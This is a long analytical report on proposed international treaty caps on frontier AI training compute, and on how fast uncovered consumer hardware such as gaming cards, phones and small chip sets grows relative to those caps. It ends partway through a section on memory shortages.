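# How compute outside a treaty grows while frontier AI training is capped

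## What would a treaty cap, and which hardware would it leave uncovered?

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several research groups have proposed one as the core of an international treaty. They reason that the most capable AI systems have so far been trained with enormous amounts of computation on specialised chips. They also argue that governments can find and count large collections of chips, whereas nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Most of the proposals aim to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely.

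None of the draft treaties would put every computer under supervision. Gaming cards, home computers, phones and small sets of AI chips would stay in private hands, and their successors would presumably be faster. If that hardware improves enough, people could at some point use it for a training run that the treaty forbids in a data centre. When that might happen depends on where the treaty sets its limits, which differ by a factor of a thousand between drafts.

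### FLOP, speed and the H100

One FLOP (floating-point operation) is an addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers that computers use for fractions. A training run adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The size of a run is the total number of FLOP it takes, which equals the speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) multiplied by the running time.

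Chip speed is usually measured against the H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. A run of 10^24 FLOP (a one with 24 zeros) would take a single H100 at full rated speed 10^24 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14), or about a billion seconds (32 years). Real runs use many chips, each working below its rated speed. A thousand H100s at half their rated speed would finish the same run in 23 days.

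A treaty can cap the total FLOP used in a training run, which roughly tracks capability. Nobody can measure that total from outside a building, so drafters also limit the size of any cluster (a set of chips that work together) that may operate without supervision. Total FLOP is computing speed multiplied by time, so a small enough cluster would need years to complete a forbidden run. Drafters also have to decide which chips the rules cover. A rule for all chips would include those in washing machines, while a rule for a short list of AI chips would miss other hardware that can do the same arithmetic.

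### The MIRI draft and the reasons for its numbers

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers consider the premature development of superintelligence an extinction risk. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full draft agreement, with commentary, for a coalition that the United States and China would lead.

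The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans post-training, the further training a model receives after its initial training, above 10^23 FLOP. A developer who plans a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it beforehand, with all the training code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. The inspectors check that the run uses only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. The treaty's technical body could revise all of these numbers and exempt applications such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

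Estimates of what uncovered machines could do depend on how the draft counts operations and how it rates hardware. Inspectors count either the 16-bit equivalent of a run's operations or the actual number in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot shrink the count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit. The draft rates hardware by multiplying speed by the number of bits, which gives an H100 the same rating in either format. A cluster running in 8-bit can thus accumulate counted FLOP at up to twice its nominal 16-bit speed.

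Any further training of a model that predates the agreement also counts as post-training, whatever its form. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had published the parameters of many of them for anyone to download. A treaty cannot recall those copies, so the team tries only to prevent large modifications. The post-training ban is therefore the easier one to break on small hardware, because doing so takes a tenth of the computation and starts from a model that is already strong.

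MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement caps training at 10^24 FLOP. The team would rather limit capabilities directly, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain. Training compute is a poorer measure, but an inspector can apply it in advance. Nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself, so the team chose a number somewhat below the training compute of good 2025 models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). It does not think those models are dangerous in the relevant sense. A 10^24 FLOP run cost around a million dollars.

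The cap is also low because MIRI, writing in 2025, imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years later. According to an estimate it cites, better methods and data cut the FLOP needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year, possibly more. The same cap would therefore allow more capable models by the time it took effect.

The 10^22 FLOP line has a more practical basis. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach it, so a hobbyist would not cross it by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. Supervising training runs in the band above it would also let the technical body see some of the algorithmic progress made despite the ban on research.

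The draft also limits hardware. Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents is a "covered chip cluster", which its owner must declare and place in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical. A higher limit would be easier to enforce because larger clusters are easier to find. They think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that detection may become quite difficult below 100. They admit elsewhere that governments probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16. They chose that number anyway because a higher limit would let unsupervised clusters reach the cap too quickly, and they mention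 8 as a possible later value.

### Other caps, and thresholds that are not caps

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 with the same ban, at 10^24 FLOP. Regulation starts at 10^21 FLOP, and the ban covers possessing and using a model as well as developing it. States would report "large concentrations" of advanced chips, but the draft doesn't give a number. It also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and has no rule for converting the shorter formats that developers mostly use, so the two caps match less exactly than they seem to.

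*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, closely resembles the MIRI agreement. It has the same three FLOP thresholds and the same limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which a note describes as twice the clearly safe limit given in the book. The differences are mostly institutional. For example, the draft allows a training run in the supervised band to go ahead if the new agency has not answered within 30 days, whereas the MIRI agreement requires explicit approval.

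Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposes a far higher cap. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the cap on training starts at 10^27 FLOP, more than any developer had used for a model when he wrote in 2025, and a second cap of 10^20 FLOP/s limits how fast anyone may run a finished model. Developers would have to report training that uses at least 10^25 FLOP and models that run at 10^18 FLOP/s or faster. Under the example rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing. A cluster of that speed has about 1,000 H100-equivalents, some 60 times the MIRI limit.

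Aguirre's looser proposal is no easier to defeat with unsupervised hardware, because it raises the cap by a larger factor than the cluster limit. A cluster just under his limit would need about 32 years at its full 16-bit speed to reach his cap. He also counts toward the cap the compute used to prepare a model's data and, if the model was trained on a larger model's outputs, the compute used to train the larger one. Anyone fine-tuning at home a published model that took 10^25 FLOP to train would start with 10^25 FLOP already counted.

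A freeze at the present frontier would allow training runs as large as the largest so far, but none larger. Developers seldom publish how much compute they use, so the level of this cap is uncertain. *Keep the Future Human* put every model of early 2025 below 10^27 FLOP, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of the technical feasibility of chip controls, reports that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. A freeze at the end of 2026 would therefore mean a cap of very roughly 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI number.

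| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires reports or supervision above | Hardware that owners must declare or submit to checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
| If Anyone Builds It | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | "Large concentrations", no number |
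| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | About 1,000 H100-equivalents |
| Freeze at the frontier of late 2026 | Very roughly 10^27 FLOP | Open | Open |

The European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, also set compute thresholds, of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP respectively, but neither limits how large a model a developer may train. Developers who cross them take on duties, such as assessing risks or publishing a safety framework. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the authorities rely on figures that developers report themselves and have no independent technical means of checking them.

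As of December 2026 no treaty cap is in force anywhere, and the United States and China, which any such treaty would need, are not publicly negotiating one. At their September summit they agreed on continued talks about "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents was possible but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. The likely reason, according to The Indian Express opinion piece *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, is that competition keeps both companies and countries from slowing down. In late November Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, according to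 Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. That agreement covers how AI systems are used and does not limit their training.

### What stays uncovered

The MIRI text is the strictest of these on hardware, so whatever it leaves uncovered would mostly be uncovered by the others too. It does not clearly exempt gaming cards as a category. Its definition of an AI chip includes graphics processors generally, along with hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, and Scher and colleagues say that no clear line separates AI chips from the rest. Gaming cards are exempt because they are slower. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a shorter summary under the same title, puts the capacity of an H100 at three to ten times that of most consumer PC hardware. The threshold of sixteen H100-equivalents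 therefore corresponds to between 48 and 160 ordinary home machines. A household, an internet café or a small office stays below that, as does any number of phones and consoles that are unconnected to one another.

Small sets of real AI chips are exempt for the same reason. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and would not have to be declared, but adding a third in the same building would make all three a covered cluster. MIRI compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so a good deal of academic and small-business hardware would remain uncovered.

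It is less clear whether the cap would cover ordinary servers, the machines behind websites and company databases. The draft defines a cluster by its total speed and lists every supercomputer as covered. On a literal reading, a big enough hall of ordinary servers is covered too, even if nobody there has ever trained a model, though a server room with a few racks would normally be exempt. Others draw the boundary by type of chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals but limits its own analysis to specialised AI chips. It excludes consumer graphics cards and general-purpose processors, and leaves to further research whether such chips could also be used to violate a treaty. In its comparison, only the MIRI draft has export controls on non-AI chips, and those restrict only sales to countries outside the agreement, so members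 could trade ordinary chips freely among themselves.

A pool of a few hundred home computers training one model over the internet would be a covered cluster. The draft counts chips as a single networked cluster if they sit in the same place, if the links between machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if their owners have networked them "to perform workloads together". Home connections rarely reach 25 Gbit/s, and the drafters chose that figure partly to leave ordinary people alone, but the last condition has no minimum speed and doesn't require the machines to be close together. The owners would be in breach as soon as they connected their machines without declaring the pool, long before they approached 10^24 FLOP. The draft separately restricts research on distributed training methods that would make such pools more useful.

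A pool of home computers would be hard to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite surveillance is reliable for facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may fail below that. Scattered home computers have no common building, cooling plant or power line to look for. Sales records would not help much either, because under the MIRI draft states need only make reasonable efforts to track sales above one H100-equivalent, and most consumer machines are well under that. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. Home computers are therefore covered only when pooled, and there is very little to enforce that rule. For a forecast, it seems right to treat them as uncovered throughout.

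### The cap and the danger level

A treaty's cap is a chosen number, but nobody knows how much training would produce a model capable of the harm the treaty exists to prevent. This amount is the danger level. It is best stated in effective compute (FLOP multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date), because a better method has the same effect as more hardware. The treaty's safety margin is the distance between the cap and the danger level.

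Suppose the danger level with 2025 methods were 10^27 FLOP. MIRI's cap of 10^24 would be a thousand times below it, while a freeze at the frontier, 10^27, would leave no margin. If the danger level were 10^25, MIRI's cap would be only ten times below it, and the freeze would permit the training it was meant to prevent. Current knowledge is not enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth. Scaling laws predict how a model's error in guessing text falls as FLOP rise, but MIRI points out that this error has no established link to dangerous abilities, and that the laws hold only if the quality of algorithms and data stays constant. MIRI calls its own cap a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the methods available before the agreement, is not enough for superintelligence, and if that turns out to be wrong, the cap leaves no margin.

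If a pool of home computers completed a 10^24 run, it would break the treaty and show that the cap no longer binds people outside the data centres. With 2025 methods, though, the resulting model would be weaker than models that anyone can already download. The danger would come later, after uncovered hardware or better algorithms had also used up the safety margin.

Scattered hardware would therefore overtake a low cap first, and it would then have the furthest to go before its models became dangerous. Matching a freeze at the frontier would take a thousand times more computation than matching a low cap, but by then the models might already be close to dangerous. Caps on training also do nothing about dangerous models that already exist. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, builds its plan on the MIRI proposal and adds that states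 would have to consolidate and monitor even small clusters capable of running catastrophically dangerous models. Running a model generally takes far less hardware than training it, so if such a model were in circulation, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents might be too high even if the training cap held.

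## How much uncovered compute exists, and how fast has it grown?

The hardware that a treaty would leave uncovered, such as gaming cards, phones and home computers, amounts to very roughly 10^22 FLOP/s at the end of 2026, or 10 million H100-equivalents. The true number could well be three times smaller or larger. Nobody keeps a register of these devices, so their combined speed is estimated from how much people have spent on hardware, how much speed a dollar bought and how long the devices last. The uncovered stock has grown by about 30% a year, far more slowly than the stock of chips in AI data centres.

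### The stock in early 2023

The best public estimate, from AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), puts the combined speed of the world's GPUs (graphics processing units) at 3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, with a range from 1.40 to 7.71 × 10^21. GPUs were designed to draw images, but they also suit AI training because both tasks consist of many simple multiplications that a chip can do at the same time. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, added less than 1% to the total.

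AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, based this figure on consulting firms' estimates of yearly GPU spending from 2017 to 2022, which it extended to earlier and later years. It multiplied each year's spending by the FLOP/s that a dollar bought that year and by the share of that year's GPUs that probably still worked, then added up the years. The best guess assumes that a GPU lasts six years on average. The low case assumes three years, and the high case assumes that every GPU bought since 2010 still runs.

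The spending figures are the weakest input because the consulting firms keep their methods behind paywalls. AI Impacts added a note in December 2024 that its figures probably reflect maximum speed, which real programs seldom reach. H100-equivalents also reflect maximum speed, so comparing the two is still fair.

AI Impacts compared its total with the training of PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022. That run took 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP, two and a half times the MIRI cap, and lasted 64 days. It used the equivalent of about 0.01% of the world's GPU capacity as of early 2023. A tiny part of the stock could therefore break a low cap, if its owners could make the chips work together.

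AI Impacts' estimate covers all GPUs, so it counts data-centre cards as well as uncovered gaming cards. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates how many AI chips each major designer sells per quarter. Its figures for January 2022 to March 2023 add up to about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a tenth of AI Impacts' best guess. The sum leaves out chips from before 2022, but they were fewer and slower. Most of the stock in early 2023 was therefore still hardware that a treaty would leave alone.

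The spending data also seem to include integrated graphics, the small GPUs inside ordinary laptop processors. These are of little use for training, so including them makes the estimate too high. Counting in 32-bit makes it too low, because most gaming cards since about 2018 have matrix-multiplication units that process 16-bit numbers perhaps two to four times as fast as the rest of the card processes 32-bit ones. Because there are errors in both directions and the range is so wide, it seems reasonable to convert one for one. The stock in early 2023 is then about 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 million.

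### A starting figure for the end of 2026

Three and three quarter years have passed since then. If the stock grew by 30% a year, it is now 2.7 times as large, or 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s. AI Impacts' low case with 20% annual growth gives 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and its high case with 45% gives 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The central figure is roughly 10 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 3 to 30 million.

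Recent sales provide a check that does not depend on the consulting firms. The market-research company Jon Peddie Research reports in *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025) that buyers spent $8.8 billion on 12.0 million desktop graphics cards in the third quarter of 2025, or about $730 per card. A chart of Epoch AI data on Steven Ponce's personal site shows that the best-value gaming card of 2022 delivered a little over 50 billion FLOP/s per dollar. At that rate, the average card of 2025 would deliver about 37 trillion FLOP/s, and a year's sales would add 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s. A stock of such cards provides only about as much compute as three years of current sales, because the older cards are slower. That comes to 5 or 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and at least 10^22 in 16-bit, close to the figure carried forward from 2023.

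The check overstates the speed per card, because the average buyer doesn't get the best value on the market. It also leaves out laptops with their own graphics chips and any improvement in value since 2022, both of which would raise the total. MIRI's ratio of three to ten ordinary machines per H100 would give a much higher result, with 150 million cards making 15 to 50 million H100-equivalents. But that ratio seems to describe good recent cards better than everything people still use.

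### AI chips, most of which a treaty would cover

The stock of AI chips has meanwhile become much larger than that of gaming cards. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to install after sale, or 12 million if they take two. These totals compare chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. For most AI chips, 16-bit arithmetic gives much the same comparison.

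Epoch AI expected total sales to date to grow two- to threefold in 2026, to between 40 and 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Shipments so far fit that forecast. *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports 3.75 million data-centre GPUs shipped in the third quarter alone. Epoch AI counts an Nvidia Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100s, so if most of those GPUs were of that class, the quarter added some 9 million H100-equivalents, close to the whole uncovered stock.

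A treaty with MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would cover almost all of these chips. The five best-equipped AI developers had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but little of the rest was in people's homes. Google and Meta together own about a third of the total and use much of it, in large data centres, to serve cloud customers and recommend content.

The number of AI chips in sets too small to declare is unknown. Even a small share of all AI chips would matter, since 1% of the total of 50 million H100-equivalents is 500,000, about as much speed as 5% of the central estimate of 10 million for all other uncovered compute. The starting figure of 10 million leaves these chips out, but its range is wide enough to allow for them.

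### Phones, consoles, ordinary computers and servers

For other kinds of device, the data support only order-of-magnitude estimates. The speeds in the table below are round assumptions for an average device in use, in 32-bit arithmetic. The numbers of phones and consoles are also round assumptions, while the counts of other devices are calculated from shipments.

| Hardware | Devices in use | Assumed speed of one device | Combined speed |
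|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop graphics cards | 150–190 million | 20–40 trillion FLOP/s | 3–8 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| Laptop graphics chips | Over 100 million | 10 trillion | About 10^21 |
| Integrated graphics | 1–2 billion | 1 trillion | 1–2 × 10^21 |
| Phones | 4–5 billion | 0.5 trillion | About 2 × 10^21 |
| Consoles | 200–300 million | 5 trillion | About 10^21 |
| Server processors | About 120 million | 4 trillion | About 5 × 10^20 |

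The lower rows represent large shipments. Peddie (2026) counts 54.9 million integrated GPUs and 8.13 million server processors shipped in the third quarter of 2026 (*Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined -3.4% sequentially and -6.5% year over year*). Server processors are the only uncovered kind with strong growth in units. Their shipments rose 23% from the year before, mainly because companies need them alongside AI chips, so many of them are in data centres that a treaty would monitor anyway.

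The number of GPUs in use is less certain than the number shipped. Peddie forecasts in *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter* that 3 billion PC GPUs of all kinds will be in use by 2029. Manufacturers ship fewer than 300 million a year, so the forecast requires the average computer to last more than ten years. The table is based on considerably fewer GPUs in use.

The evidence for consoles is even thinner. Wccftech's *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers* reports that Tim Sweeney, chief executive of the games company Epic, claims Fortnite players' machines can draw up to 30 gigawatts. At 300 watts each, that would be 100 million computers and consoles, which is plausible for a very popular game. The AI chips in Epoch AI's data explorer would draw a little over 10 gigawatts. Comparing the two figures overstates the gaming machines'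 compute, because Sweeney adds up the whole player base as if everyone were playing at once, and a gaming machine does far less AI arithmetic per watt than an AI chip.

Desktop graphics cards matter most for training. They have more total speed than any other kind of device in the table, and that speed is spread across far fewer devices, since it would take about 60 phones to match one card. They also have their own fast memory and the matrix units that training uses, and their owners can run any program on them, which console makers generally prevent on consoles. Phones, integrated graphics and server processors add a lot of nominal speed, but they would be the last choice for training a large model. Laptop graphics chips are slower versions of desktop cards, and small sets of AI chips are by far the best hardware for training. The growth of the useful part of the stock therefore depends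 mainly on gaming hardware.

### How much more speed a dollar buys each year

The longest measurement of price-performance is in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu. They collected the launch prices and 32-bit speeds of 470 GPU models from 2006 to 2021 and fitted a constant growth rate. FLOP/s per dollar grew about 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72).

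Two subsets gave somewhat different results. For 26 GPU models that researchers commonly used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years (40% a year), but with so few models the difference from the full set could be chance. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspect that laboratories had begun to buy better cards. For the GPUs with the best value in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years (26% a year), a statistically significant difference from the full set. Most of these GPUs were presumably gaming cards, since manufacturers charge much more for professional models of similar speed.

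One earlier study found that a tenfold improvement took 5 years, while another found that it took almost 15. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has spoken of a 25-fold gain in speed every five years, which would mean doubling every 1.1 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found that this strongly overstates the trend, and they consider a doubling time below two years or above three implausible. One weakness of their regression for estimating a stock is that it counts each GPU model once, whether it sold ten thousand units or ten million.

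Ponce's chart suggests a faster pace for gaming cards. The best-value card rose from about 500 million FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar in 2008 (Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280) to over 50 billion in 2022 (AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX). A hundredfold gain in 14 years is 39% a year. But this compares just two cards from a chart of only 51 GPUs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which uses Epoch AI data for the same measure, includes only GPUs that developers used to train major AI models. If the same is true of Ponce's data, it omits the cheap cards that many gamers buy. The 39% is therefore better treated as an upper estimate. No comparable measurement covers gaming cards released after 2022.

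AI chips have improved faster. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, and found that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then almost doubled in a year as buyers switched to the Blackwell generation. Three years with one big jump is a short period from which to infer a trend, but a longer comparison supports it. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast, so it provides about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is also growth of 49% a year.

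Part of the gap comes from what the studies measure. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu counted ordinary 32-bit operations, whereas Epoch AI's newer series counts operations in the formats that suit AI best. Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports that doubling for chip speed within one number format, with further gains from shorter formats and matrix units. Gaming cards also received some of these units, so their 16-bit speed has probably grown faster than their 32-bit speed. But a manufacturer can introduce matrix units only once, so later gains have to come from making them larger or faster.

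### How many cards people buy, and how long they keep them

Gamers have not bought more graphics cards over time. Xebec's semiconductor forum post *An Ask* collects older figures from Jon Peddie Research, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs GPU market share from Nvidia as GPU shipments rise slightly* gives those for 2022 to 2024. *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) has the latest figures.

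| Year | Desktop graphics cards shipped |
|---|---|
| 2007 | About 97 million |
| 2010 | About 73 million |
| 2015 | 44 million |
| 2019 and 2020 | About 40 million a year |
| 2022 | Nearly 38 million |
| 2023 | About 31 million |
| 2024 | 34.7 million |
| 2025 | 44.8 million |
| 2028 (forecast) | 33.6 million |

Graphics card sales fell by an average of about 4% a year from 2007 to 2025, but all of the decline came before 2015. Since then, sales have fluctuated around 40 million a year. They rose in 2025 partly because gamers bought early to avoid price increases. In the third quarter of 2026, manufacturers shipped 11.2 million cards, 6.6% fewer than a year earlier.

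Desktop card sales alone understate the market, since many gamers have moved to laptops. Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* estimates that manufacturers sold about 20 million separate graphics chips for desktops and laptops in the second quarter of 2026. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* reports that 12.5 million of these were desktop cards. The shift to laptops has therefore offset some of the decline in desktop units, but a laptop chip is slower than a desktop card of the same generation because it has less power and cooling.

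There is little hard evidence on how long GPUs last. AI Impacts based its average of six years on anecdotes that a GPU survives about five years of heavy use and seven or more of moderate use. Its low estimate of three years comes from a study of Titan, an American supercomputer whose GPUs ran around the clock. Epoch AI assumes three to six years for Nvidia's AI chips.

Dividing the number of graphics cards in use by yearly sales gives an indirect estimate of how long gamers keep them. In December 2025 Peddie forecast 152 million cards in use by 2029, with sales of about 34 million a year. In mid-2026 he forecast 193 million by 2030, with sales of about 42 million a year. The two totals differ by about a quarter, so the number of cards in use is poorly known, but both forecasts imply a service life of about four and a half years. Many owners sell or give away a card when they replace it,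 so the hardware may run for longer. Five years is a fair middle value.

### How sales turn into a growing stock

The installed stock in any year is the sum of what people bought in that year and in each earlier year whose devices still work. Each year's contribution is the number of devices sold multiplied by the speed of one device. If devices last L years, then

stock = N₀v₀ + N₁v₁ + … + N_(L−1)v_(L−1)

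where N₀ and v₀ are the number and speed of the devices sold this year, N₁ and v₁ those of last year, and so on.

If unit sales grow at a steady annual rate n and the speed of new devices grows at a steady annual rate g, each term in the sum, and therefore the whole stock, grows by a factor of (1 + n)(1 + g) each year. Falling sales can offset part of the gain from faster devices. For example, if new devices become 30% faster each year but sales fall by 4% a year, the stock grows by a factor of 1.30 × 0.96, or about 25% a year.

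The rate g is not quite the same as growth in price-performance, because spending more per card makes the average card faster even without any gain in price-performance. In Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's data, speed per GPU doubled every 2.31 years and speed per dollar every 2.46 years, so the price per GPU rose by only about 2% a year and the two rates are nearly interchangeable.

If sales are flat, every card lasts exactly five years and each year's cards are 30% faster than the last, the total speed of the cards in use grows by 30% a year even though their number stays the same. For example, if the oldest cards in use have a speed of 1, the four younger sets have speeds of 1.30, 1.69, 2.20 and 2.86, for a total of 9.04. The next year, people replace the oldest set with new cards that have a speed of 3.71, which raises the total to 11.76. The average card in use is 63% as fast as a new one, or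 about as fast as a new card sold a little under two years earlier.

The service life doesn't affect this steady growth rate, but it does affect the size of the stock. The stock equals 2.4 times the latest year's sales with a three-year life, 3.2 times with five years and 3.8 times with eight. It rises less than proportionally with service life because very old cards are too slow to add much. Older chips matter even less in the faster-growing stock of AI chips. Epoch AI found in an earlier data series that the older generations make up less than half of Nvidia's total about four years after their introduction.

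Because owners replace their cards gradually, growth in the stock also lags behind changes in how fast cards improve. If cards had not improved for years and then began improving by 30% a year, the stock would grow by only 6% in the first year, because four fifths of it would still be old cards. Growth would reach 13% in the second year, 20% in the third, 26% in the fourth and the full 30% only in the fifth. If the cards in the example stopped improving tomorrow, the stock would still grow by 21% in the next year, 14% in the year after and a total of 58% over four years, as people replaced their old cards with the best ones available. A halt in chip development would thus take about one service life to have its full effect on the uncovered stock.

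### Why the stock of AI chips grew so much faster

The world's AI chip capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), according to Epoch AI's fit to quarterly sales. If the stock of gaming cards grows 30% a year, it takes four and a half years to grow by the same factor as AI chip capacity does in one. In early 2023, the hardware that a treaty would not cover had about ten times the combined speed of the AI chips sold since the start of 2022. By the end of 2026, the AI chips sold since the start of 2022 have four to six times the combined speed of the uncovered hardware.

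Better chips explain only a small part of this growth. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold by Epoch AI's measure. Over the same period, spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from under $4 billion a quarter to $60 billion (in 2025 dollars). Companies bought many more chips, and more expensive ones, every year. Households did not, and their hardware became faster almost entirely because the chips improved.

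The 3.3-fold growth rate therefore reflects a surge of investment in the data centres that a treaty would monitor. Applying it to gaming cards would badly overstate how fast the uncovered stock can grow.

### Historical growth rates for the uncovered stock

The central case combines the 33% annual improvement for all GPUs with the flat unit sales of the past decade. The result is rounded down to 30% because best-value cards improved more slowly than the average model. The low case combines the 26% for best-value cards with the long decline in unit sales. The high case combines Ponce's 39% for the best gaming cards with sales growth of about 6% a year between 2022 and 2025.

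Two older totals loosely support this range. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity*, which the project marks as out of date, estimated the combined capacity of all the world's computers at between 2 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2015. Reaching the early 2023 GPU total from there would require growth of 14% to 51% a year, or 31% starting from the geometric mean of the two 2015 bounds. The two totals do not cover the same hardware, so the close match with the central case is partly luck.

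The same page cites much higher rates from Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, who found that general-purpose computing grew by 61% a year from 1986 to 2007. Households and offices were buying their first computers then, so the number of machines rose along with their speed. Growth in unit numbers has largely ended in the market for desktop cards, and the high case leaves it out.

| Case | Speed of new devices | Unit sales | Growth of the stock | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
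|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +26% a year | −4% a year | About 20% a year | 3.8 years | 6-fold |
| Central | +33% a year | Flat | About 30% a year | 2.6 years | 14-fold |
| High | +39% a year | +6% a year | About 45% a year | 1.9 years | 41-fold |

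## Would that growth continue while frontier training is frozen?

The uncovered stock would probably keep growing during a freeze, at about 25% a year compared with the historical 30%. Growth could range from 10% to 45%, because a freeze would affect consumer hardware in two opposite ways. AI companies would spend less on chips, leaving manufacturers less money to develop better ones, but they would also stop outbidding gamers and PC makers for memory and factory capacity.

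The AI boom contributed little to the historical rate of improvement in graphics chips. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's measurements ended in 2021, before spending on AI chips surged. Buyers of phones, games and ordinary servers paid for most of the progress in those years, and they would still be buying during a freeze. But the 49% yearly improvement in AI chips comes from the boom years, so it is a poor guide to the rate during a freeze.

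### How AI demand crowds out consumer hardware

The clearest evidence is the memory shortage of 2026. Computers, phones and graphics cards all need DRAM, the fast memory that holds data while a processor uses it. Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked DRAM, so data centres and households compete for the output of the same few manufacturers. In *PC shipments could drop 20% by year's end*, Jacobs cites figures from the market-research firm IDC showing that AI data centres were on track to take 70% of the world's high-end DRAM in 2026.

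Manufacturers have not been able to raise output to match. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4%. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high.

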